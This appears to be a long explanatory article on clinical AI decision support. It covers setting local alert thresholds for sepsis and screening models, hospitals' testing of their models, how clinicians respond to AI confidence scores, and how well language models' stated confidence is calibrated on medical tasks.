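Earlier and later results for Epic's models show the same effect. In the 2021 Michigan study, according to Healthcare Innovation, staff would have had to evaluate 15 patients to find one case if the model alerted once per patient. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis within four hours, the figure was 109. In the four-system validation, Wong and colleagues found that staff would need to evaluate 4 to 8 alerts for each case of sepsis at any later point in the stay, but 24 to 69 for each case that began within four hours.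 The longer period may suit a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watchlist, while the shorter one is closer to the situation of a doctor who has just received an alert.

Counting by stay does not always make a model look better. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Lichtner, 2026) applied a model trained on US data to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 when every hourly prediction counted, and about the same when only each patient's highest score did. It fell to 0.61 when only a single prediction, six hours before onset, counted. Longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance, so the comparison depends on which group stays longer. The highest-score results improved when patients without sepsis were followed for about as long as patients with sepsis were before onset. A hospital therefore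 can't apply a standard correction to a published PPV or AUROC to account for how the researchers counted.

Silencing repeat alerts also complicates the choice of threshold. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. This figure may understate how useful the alerts are, because the calculation appears to count the silent hours as misses even if the first alert had already led a doctor to watch the patient closely. Even so, a hospital should test its threshold and its silencing rule together.

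The Boston data also suggest that a hospital may need more than one threshold. In the first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached a score of 25, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Among patients over 69, that threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 32% of patients without sepsis. In the youngest group, it caught 35% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1%. A hospital with many older patients would get far more alerts at a threshold of 25 than one with mostly young patients.

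A threshold also stops being valid when the model changes. Versions 1 and 2 both give scores from 0 to 100, but Epic recommended a threshold of 6 for version 1 in the county emergency departments and 25 as a starting point for version 2. In Boston, half of all stays never scored above 3 on version 2, while a quarter reached 13 or more. A hospital that upgraded but kept its threshold of 6 would therefore flag between a quarter and a half of all stays. A threshold of 25 flagged 14%.

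### Tuberculosis and breast screening

The World Health Organization advises tuberculosis screening programmes to set their own thresholds for software that reads chest X-rays. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score at or above the threshold go on to have a laboratory test, usually of sputum. The WHO has recommended such software for people aged 15 and over since 2021.

Thresholds differ for good reasons. Scars from earlier tuberculosis or other lung diseases can raise scores, and are more common in some populations than in others. Products also use different scales. A programme that can afford fewer laboratory tests will need a higher threshold, even with the same software and similar patients, and changing the software's scores would not remove that difference.

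Setting a local threshold properly takes a lot of data. A programme has to give the laboratory test to people with low scores too, to find out how many cases a threshold would miss. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, a study of 1,000 people will include about ten cases. Missing one of them lowers the measured sensitivity by 10 percentage points, which is too coarse for choosing between similar thresholds. To get 100 cases, the programme would need to X-ray and test about 10,000 people. Programmes with the least money for tests will probably find this hardest.

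A breast screening programme may need different thresholds for different machines, as in the Swiss study of mammography devices. A hospital may also have to reset its thresholds when a tool moves to a new site or a machine's software changes.

A programme may need different thresholds for different machines to treat similar women alike. If it applied one threshold to all its machines, a woman's chance of being flagged would depend partly on which machine took her picture.

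### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital can adjust a threshold to its own patients only if it has tested the model on them. Two estimates of how many US hospitals have done so differ widely. According to MedTech Dive, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. ONC's figures for the same year are 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias.

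Both figures come from the same survey and even from the same number of model-using hospitals, 1,696. The difference almost certainly comes from hospitals that tested only part of what they use. Respondents could say that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models, and ONC's totals include everyone except those who said none or did not know:

| Models tested for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
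|---|---|---|
| All or most | 63% | 71% |
| Some or few | 17% | 11% |
| Total | 80% | 82% |

Nong's 61% is close to the 63% in the first row, and her 44% for bias matches the stricter count in ONC's data. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also counts a hospital as testing only if it has evaluated most or all of its models. The remaining two-point gap could come from how each analysis handled missing answers.

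The stricter count is more useful here, because a hospital that has tested one of its ten models may never have tested the one that triggers its sepsis alert. It also rose by eight points in a year, while the total rose by two. In 2024, a further 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, so only about 3% said they had tested none of their models.

Neither estimate covers calibration or thresholds. The survey question gives "sensitivity or specificity" as examples of accuracy. A hospital that calculated either must have used some threshold, but the survey does not record which one, or whether anyone compared it with alternatives. The question also accepts data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its system had tested the model at a large teaching hospital. Hospitals reported these answers themselves, usually through the person in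 charge of IT, and some may have overstated what they do because of concern about bias in AI.

Testing is much less common in hospitals with fewer resources. ONC's breakdown, which appears to use the stricter count, puts the 2024 rate at 76% for hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 41% for independent ones. The rate was 59% for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, and 74% for all others. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally, probably because building and testing models require similar skills. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals also skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical capacity,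 no financial incentive, underestimating the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it.

Even a hospital that wants to test its own threshold may have too few patients. With 1,000 stays a year, it would see about 33 sepsis cases at the Boston rate of 3.3%. If its alert caught 60% of them, the true sensitivity could easily be anywhere from about 43% to 77%. The hospital could not tell from one year's data whether a threshold of 20 or 30 was better, and it would probably keep the vendor's default.

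### Separating justified differences from the rest

Comparing two hospitals' thresholds does not show whether they treat patients differently. Suppose one acts at a score of 14 and the other at 37, the scores that gave equal sensitivity at Michigan and Emory. If patients who score about the threshold have a 6% risk of sepsis at both hospitals, the hospitals are applying the same policy on different scales. If the risks are 3% and 20%, the policies differ, and each hospital should be able to explain why. The first might use its alert to prompt a quick check by a nurse, while the second might have few staff or already check its patients every hour.

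If neither hospital can give such a reason, their thresholds probably differ because of a default setting or a lack of data. One may have kept the vendor's starting value, while the other raised its threshold after staff complained about alerts. Neither hospital would have used the actual risk at its threshold, so the difference would not be evidence of what patients need.

Defaults can also lead hospitals to use the same threshold when they should use different ones. Michigan and the two county emergency departments all used a threshold of 6, although their patients differed greatly and the alert fired in about 18% of stays at Michigan and 4.9% of encounters at the county departments. If the real risk at a score of 6 also differed, some patients with the same risk got an alert in one place but not in the other.

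To sort existing thresholds in this way, researchers would need to know each hospital's threshold, the action it triggers and the observed risk among patients who score close to it. Published studies mostly report PPV, which is the average risk of everyone above the threshold. A hospital can have a PPV of 14% even if patients who just reach its threshold have a risk of 3%. The risk of those patients shows how many false alarms the hospital is accepting for each extra case it finds.

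## How do doctors respond when an AI states its confidence?

Doctors still have to decide what to do when a score passes the hospital's threshold, and they differ greatly in how far they follow AI tools. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists while their hospital system introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism on scans. Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms it flagged, while others accepted almost all. Judging who was right requires a standard for how much a score should change a doctor's mind.

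### How an ideal reader would use a score

Suppose 10% of the patients who get a chest X-ray at a hospital have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at one X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 25%, while an AI tool with calibrated scores puts it at 50% for the same X-ray.

If the two judgements rest on independent evidence, the radiologist can combine them using odds:

combined odds = radiologist's odds × AI's odds / odds from prevalence alone

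The prevalence gives odds of 1/9, the radiologist's 25% gives 1/3 and the AI's 50% gives 1. The combined odds are (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/9) = 3, which is a probability of 75%.

Independence here means that the radiologist's evidence does not help predict the AI's score, either among patients with pneumonia or among patients without it. That might be roughly true if the radiologist used only the patient's fever and blood tests, and the AI used only the image. But when both use the same image, they may be reacting to the same shadow, in which case the formula counts it twice. If the AI's score already reflects everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist's evidence adds nothing and the correct probability is 50%.

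The rule that works in every case starts with the AI's odds and adjusts them only for what the doctor knows beyond the score:

correct odds = AI's odds × (frequency of the doctor's findings in sick patients with that AI score / their frequency in healthy patients with that AI score)

Doctors can't work out at the bedside how likely a disease is given both their own probability and the AI's. Researchers can estimate this by having doctors judge many cases without AI, then checking how often the disease was present for each combination of the two probabilities.

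Counting the same evidence twice can even move a doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist's estimate is 50%, the AI's score is 20%, and the score again reflects everything the radiologist saw. The radiologist should lower the estimate to 20%. But 20% is higher than the prevalence of 10%, so a radiologist who treats the score as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 69%. Giving the AI only half its proper weight (on the log-odds scale) reduces the error, but the radiologist still raises the estimate, to 60%.

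### Radiologists who gained almost nothing

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with this standard. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and gave a probability for each possible finding, using the image alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Few of these findings have a definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

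The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Clinical history did. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data and found an average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. (Accuracy is probably this high because most of the 15 findings are absent from most X-rays, so "no" is usually right.)

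The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. They did better with the AI when it was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. It also helped them when they were unsure themselves and made them do worse when they were confident. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the extra information could not have made them worse on average.

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations, and a combination of two errors fitted best. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Treating the two as independent can explain the harm, as in the example where the radiologist went from 50% to 60%. A doctor who only underweights the AI still does better with it than without it, so that error alone cannot explain the harm.

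The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The study tested one algorithm and used expert opinion as the standard, so this conclusion may not apply to other tools. The finding that radiologists give the AI too little weight has more support, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found underweighting in a separate experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations.

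Doctors in other specialties are reluctant to change their minds too. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six simulated studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. Each participant gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. When the AI disagreed, they kept their first answer 72% of the time, ranging from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee MRI.

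Doctors kept their answer more often than they changed it, even when the AI was right and they were wrong. Their accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points in the pooled results, though the paper's abstract gives 2. The analysis does not separate the AI's answers by stated confidence, so it shows how readily doctors change their minds but not how they respond to a confidence score.

Agreement rates from routine care are harder to interpret. In the embolism study, which covered more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. One would expect this gap if few of the scanned patients had an embolism, since PPV falls with prevalence. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged embolisms at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or started to check it less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham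 and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, but this does not show which explanation is correct.

### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) cite their 2023 randomised trial as evidence that incorrect AI predictions can lead clinicians to incorrect diagnoses. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu describe what appears to be the same trial in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*. They report that a biased AI model made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that explanations of the model's reasoning did not help.

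Jabbour and colleagues measured this kind of harm in the 2025 study. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and showed each of them nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, then chose treatments. They saw the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100.

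The model was right in 75% of its predictions, but the researchers selected 28 that were nearly all wrong and tested clinicians on those. Clinicians judged these conditions correctly 66% of the time without AI and 56% of the time when they saw the wrong scores. Most of the harm was overdiagnosis, as the false-positive rate rose from 27% to 43%. The false-negative rate rose from 39% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

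This ten-point fall applies only to cases where the AI was wrong. The tool's overall effect would also include the much larger number of cases where it was right. The fall is consistent with the evidence of under-use, because doctors can give a tool too little weight on average and still follow some of its mistakes.

### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

AI advice can change how sure doctors are without changing their diagnosis. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten radiology residents in Romania read 112 mammography examinations, one breast at a time, for 2,230 readings in total. The residents gave each breast a BI-RADS category, a standard 1 to 5 rating of how suspicious the images look, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they read the same images again,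 this time with their earlier answers and the AI's result, which was "no findings" or low, medium or high suspicion.

The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. The share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be chance. Of the 216 changed classifications, 131 moved closer to the experts' and 80 further away.

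The residents improved more on the cases that matter most for patients. Of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5, the residents put 72.0% in those categories at first and 82.3% the second time. The study used expert opinion as its standard, so the results might be different if judged against biopsies.

In 325 readings the residents changed only their confidence, and for 83% of these they gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason. The only other reasons they could choose were a finding they had overlooked and "other/unclear", so a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed with them had no option that fitted. The 83% may therefore not all reflect automation bias. Some increase in confidence is reasonable when the AI agrees, but less than if the AI had looked at different evidence.

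The study also had no control arm in which residents read the images a second time without AI, so some of the changes could have come from taking a second look or from four more weeks of training. The residents changed something in 77% of the readings where their initial confidence was 1, compared with 5% where it was 5. They would probably have reconsidered many of those uncertain readings even without AI.

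Doctors' confidence can also become more accurate with AI. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 consultant radiologists each reviewed 100 brain MRI cases. They predicted from scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would show up brightly after the patient received the dye. With AI, their balanced accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3%, and their average confidence rose from 6.9 to 7.2 out of 10.

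If the radiologists' confidence had been perfectly calibrated, accuracy would have risen by 10 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. It rose by 5.1 percentage points without AI and 10.5 with AI. But the AI alone reached 82.4% accuracy, so these radiologists still appear to have given it too little weight.

### Does it help to hide unreliable predictions?

If wrong predictions mislead doctors, a hospital could show only the reliable ones. Simulations of this approach usually assume that when a prediction is withheld, doctors decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption by randomly assigning 134 of their 259 clinicians to a version that replaced the 28 unreliable predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The other 125 saw every score.

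Overall accuracy largely recovered, but clinicians made different mistakes than they did without AI:

| For the conditions with unreliable predictions | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False-positive rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| False-negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Compared with no AI, using the AI with its scores hidden led to about 30 fewer false diagnoses and 35 more missed ones per 1,000 judgements, given that roughly half of these conditions were present. If missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, clinicians did slightly worse with this version than with no AI. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the 35% relative increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

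Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to pass a check that they understood it before continuing. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen made the other conditions easier to think of. A third possibility is that the message made the case seem harder. Clinicians rated these cases as slightly more difficult, and slower, more deliberate reasoning may lead to more errors. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

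The test favored selective display because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong. A real system has to estimate this, so it will hide some good predictions and show some bad ones. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later cases. This makes the comparison with no AI weaker than the comparison between the two versions.

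### When the stated confidence is too high or too low

The experiments that varied how well an AI's confidence matched its accuracy did not test clinicians on diagnoses. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people chose which of three cities each photograph showed. They then saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

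| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting right advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

An error of ten percentage points in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, removed about 40% of the benefit. Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the error.

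Li and colleagues then ran the experiment with another 126 people and told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also got feedback after each practice task and a summary of the AI's performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

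The participants lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. Ideally, they would have corrected the confidence by ten points and kept using the answers. The researchers gave the warning and the feedback together, so it is unclear which caused the loss of trust. Still, the result is a reason to correct a score before doctors see it instead of warning them that it is wrong.

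In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report an even larger effect of calibration, but they use the word in an unusual way. They asked 184 members of the public to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that came with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 when it was "miscalibrated".

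In this study, an answer counted as "calibrated" if it was right and had high confidence, or wrong and had low confidence. All other answers counted as miscalibrated, except those to the five puzzles with medium confidence. By that definition, a tool that gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time would be miscalibrated in one case in five. The study therefore compares cases where the confidence supported the right decision with cases where it supported the wrong one. People followed the confidence in both, but the 18-point difference does not show how much a hospital would gain from recalibrating a tool.

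Doctors may also find it hard to judge an AI's reliability for themselves. Sakamoto and colleagues gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 written cases, each with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. Half of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. They were right 61.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their diagnostic accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 46% for the physicians who were not asked. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI also gave no confidence scores, which might have helped the physicians.

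### A fall in overrides without any clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that uses confidence scores and transparency. No clinician accepted or rejected any diagnosis in the study, so the reported fall in the rate at which clinicians overrode AI diagnoses under this framework, from 87.64% to 33.29%, does not measure how clinicians behaved.

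The researchers took 6,689 archived cases of heart disease from a Boston hospital and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, generate a diagnosis for each. The model also rated its own confidence and how clearly it had explained itself. A formula then combined three numbers:

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ depended on the model's rating of its own explanation. Similarity measured how closely the diagnosis matched the one in the patient's record, and the length term was higher for diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The researchers counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score fell below a threshold of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.70, which also depended on the self-rating.

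The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from adjusting the formula and its thresholds. Moving a threshold changes how many cases fall below it, regardless of what a doctor would have thought of them. The finding that high-confidence diagnoses had fewer overrides also follows largely from the formula, which gives those diagnoses higher scores. A hospital could not use the formula to decide whether to trust a new diagnosis, because calculating similarity requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

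Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports an override rate of 1.7% for diagnoses with a confidence of 90% or more, but the counts beside it, 390 out of 2,298, give 17%. Yu and colleagues call for clinical validation, and until someone does that, the study is not evidence about how doctors respond to confidence scores.

### Why doctors respond differently

There is only weak evidence that experience explains the differences between doctors. An earlier analysis of 140 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which Martin takes as a starting point, found that AI helped some and harmed others. Neither years of experience, nor a specialism in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit.

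In the respiratory failure study, wrong scores reduced the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 percentage points and that of physicians by 6. This fits the idea that people with less medical training rely more on AI, but the groups were too small for Jabbour and colleagues to test the difference. The groups also differ in role, since nurse practitioners and physician assistants typically work under a physician's supervision.

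Doctors' own accuracy and calibration may matter more. Studying this is difficult because a radiologist who happens to do badly on the cases without AI will seem to improve with it, even if the AI has no effect. Martin therefore measured each radiologist's ability on different cases from those used to measure accuracy without AI in the comparison. Lower accuracy alone was not quite a significant predictor of a larger gain (p = 0.052). When Martin also took account of calibration, measured as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy, both mattered:

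- radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.69 percentage points more from AI
- radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.49 points more

These differences are as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. They are plausible because less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, and those who know when they are likely to be wrong can tell when to take advice. But the link with calibration was no longer significant when Martin measured calibration with expected calibration error (p = 0.24), or when he used a group of 140 radiologists intended to match the earlier analysis. The link also doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make AI more useful to them.

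The evidence that display matters is stronger, because Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to the two versions. Whether doctors decide before or after seeing the AI's output may also matter. In the studies by Cabitza and colleagues, doctors had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which could have made them more reluctant to change it. In the respiratory failure study, clinicians saw the AI's scores before they decided. The tasks and tools also differed, so comparing these studies cannot isolate the effect of order.

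Past false alarms could plausibly make doctors distrust a tool, especially on wards where alerts are frequent. None of these experiments varied how many false alarms clinicians had already seen. Fregosi and colleagues kept wrong advice out of the first three puzzles because of this risk, but they did not test what would have happened if they had included it. In the embolism study, radiologists rejected fewer positive results over time, but it is unclear whether the tool's early record was the reason.

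Even less evidence supports fear of liability as an explanation, because none of the experiments varied who would be responsible for a mistake. Fear of liability could also make doctors either more or less likely to accept the AI's results. A radiologist might accept a flagged embolism because the warning would be on record if they dismissed it and it turned out to be real. But a radiologist who expects to be blamed for any error may prefer to rely on their own reading. Online studies with archived or written cases are poorly suited to testing these effects, since no patient can be harmed and nobody can sue.

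## Can the confidence that language models state be trusted?

A confidence score doesn't help a doctor, even one who gives it exactly the right weight, if right and wrong answers get the same score. Several recent tests have found language models that state nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Other ways of getting a confidence score from a model sometimes work better than asking it to state one.

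### Three ways to get a confidence score

The simplest way is to ask the model to state a figure with its diagnosis, which gives a verbalised confidence.

Another way to get a confidence score is to read the probabilities of the model's words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. If a question has options A to D, the probability of "B" where the answer begins can serve as a confidence score. This is harder for a diagnosis in free text, because the model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", so that each phrase has a lower probability than the diagnosis. Tang and Chen make this objection to token probabilities in general. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the final answer may also have a probability near 100% just because the reasoning has already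 led to it.

The remaining way is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. If 12 of 20 answers are A and 8 are B, the majority share is 60%. A measure based on entropy also counts how the other answers are spread:

agreement = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i, and k is the number of options. With five options, a 12–8 split has an agreement of 0.58 and a 12–4–4 split has 0.41, although the majority share is 60% in both. Agreement measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has a perfect agreement of 1.

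Asking and sampling work with any product that answers questions, but sampling multiplies the cost. A hospital can read word probabilities only if the vendor provides them, which only some do, or if it runs an open model on its own computers. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, consider stated confidence the most practical of these options, but note that the figures are poorly calibrated unless developers train the model to improve them.

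### Why a stated figure can be wrong

When a model states 90% confidence in an answer, nothing in how it generates that figure ensures that 90% of such answers are right. The model may have learned only which figures usually follow a confident diagnosis. The reason the figures are so often too high is less certain.

One suspected cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Senoglu and colleagues cite research showing that models' estimates of their own accuracy are fairly well calibrated after initial training, but that their word probabilities become less reliable after training on human preferences. Tang and Chen argue that this later training raises accuracy but also inflates confidence. However, a change in word probabilities does not by itself explain the confidence figures that models state in text.

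Scoring that counts only right answers may also contribute to overconfidence. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than saying "I don't know." *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) reports on two medical image models trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program could check. One stated full confidence for 1,060 of 1,061 questions and the other for all 1,061. These results fit this explanation, but showing that the rewards were responsible would require comparing the same models before and after training.

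Tang and Chen suspect that the text format itself contributes to poor calibration. They trained two versions of one medical model on the same images, one that wrote its answers as text and one that returned a probability for every option. The second version's calibration error, measured as reliability, was 9 to 126 times lower in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. However, it also learned from more labels per image and had an extra trained component, so the format alone may not explain the improvement.

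### Heart tracings

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) tested two commercial models on 36 heart tracings. The patients had all had emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, which found a blocked artery in 24 of them. In February 2026, each model judged every tracing in five separate sessions, answering yes or no and stating its confidence.

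| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when right | 75.1% | 93.9% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 72.7% | 92.7% |
| Brier score | 0.230 | 0.400 |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Stating 50% confidence every time gives no information and would get a Brier score of 0.25. Gemini scored worse than that, and ChatGPT scored slightly better, at 0.230. But if ChatGPT's individual answers were right as often as its majority answers, it would have got a better score, 0.222, by stating 67% every time.

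The differences in confidence between right and wrong answers were statistically significant for both models, but the test appears to have treated five answers about one tracing as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. In any case, a gap of one or two percentage points is too small for a doctor to act on.

Gemini's answers also changed between sessions. Its agreement score (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24) implies that two sessions gave opposite answers for roughly a third of the tracings. One answer in each opposing pair must be wrong, so at least a sixth of all answers were wrong and accuracy was at most about 83%. Its average confidence, above 92%, was therefore too high, and a hospital could have found this out without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

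Akar and colleagues measured how well each tool ranked patients by their chance of a blocked artery. The AUROC was 0.81 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Gemini, compared with 0.96 for Queen of Hearts, a neural network built for this task. To calculate these figures, the researchers turned a "yes" at 75% into 75 and a "no" at 75% into 25, then averaged the five sessions. A model that always stated 75% could score well if its yes-or-no answers were good, so the AUROCs are not evidence that a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

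### Skin photographs and simulated patients

Constant confidence is a particular problem if a hospital wants to use it to decide which patients need a specialist. Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, using 318 cases that three dermatologists had already reviewed. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each listed up to three diagnoses per case, with a confidence from 1 to 5 for every diagnosis.

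The average confidence in the top diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2 for all three models, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5. The models' confidence barely changed with how sure the dermatologists had been. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A clinic that referred patients when the model's confidence was low would miss most of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

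Diagnoses with higher confidence matched the dermatologists' more often, but that comparison included the models' second and third diagnoses, which generally had lower confidence than the first. The pattern may therefore reflect how the models ranked their guesses for each patient, which doesn't help a clinic decide which patients' diagnoses to trust. Even at a confidence of 5, only 67% of Gemini's diagnoses and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's appeared on any of the three dermatologists' lists.

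The model may correctly diagnose cases that dermatologists find hard, so these correlations do not directly measure whether its confidence predicts its errors. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the most expensive models because of their cost.

In other settings, stated confidence does change, but by more than accuracy does. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six models on simulated patients. The models interviewed and examined each patient, gave a first diagnosis, then ordered tests and gave a final one. The average confidence of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 38% at the first diagnosis to 78% at the final one, while its accuracy rose from 15% to 32%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, confidence rose from 45% to 77% and accuracy from 17% to 35%. Accuracy counts only exact matches for the top diagnosis, so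 crediting close answers would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### RadLE 2.0

Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, is a test of difficult scans from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. In the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the best model, GPT-5, got 30% of 50 cases right, compared with 45% for radiology trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

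The second version also tests confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". Right answers earned more points at higher confidence, wrong answers lost as many points as right ones would have earned, and "I don't know" scored zero.

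Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying cases to hand to a radiologist. Open models and those built for medicine gave answers for nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. According to the CRASH Lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had answered fewer cases.

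This scoring does not reward calibration as such. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the stated confidence puts x points at stake, the expected score is:

p × x − (1 − p) × x = (2p − 1) × x

When p is above 50%, the result is positive and grows with x. The best strategy is so to state the highest confidence whether p is 51% or 99%, and to answer "I don't know" when p is below 50%. A high score shows that a model can tell when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A doctor deciding whether to treat without a further test may need to know whether the probability is 60% or 95%, but this score does not reward a model for distinguishing the two. The lab has announced a full paper on the results.

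### Does agreement work better?

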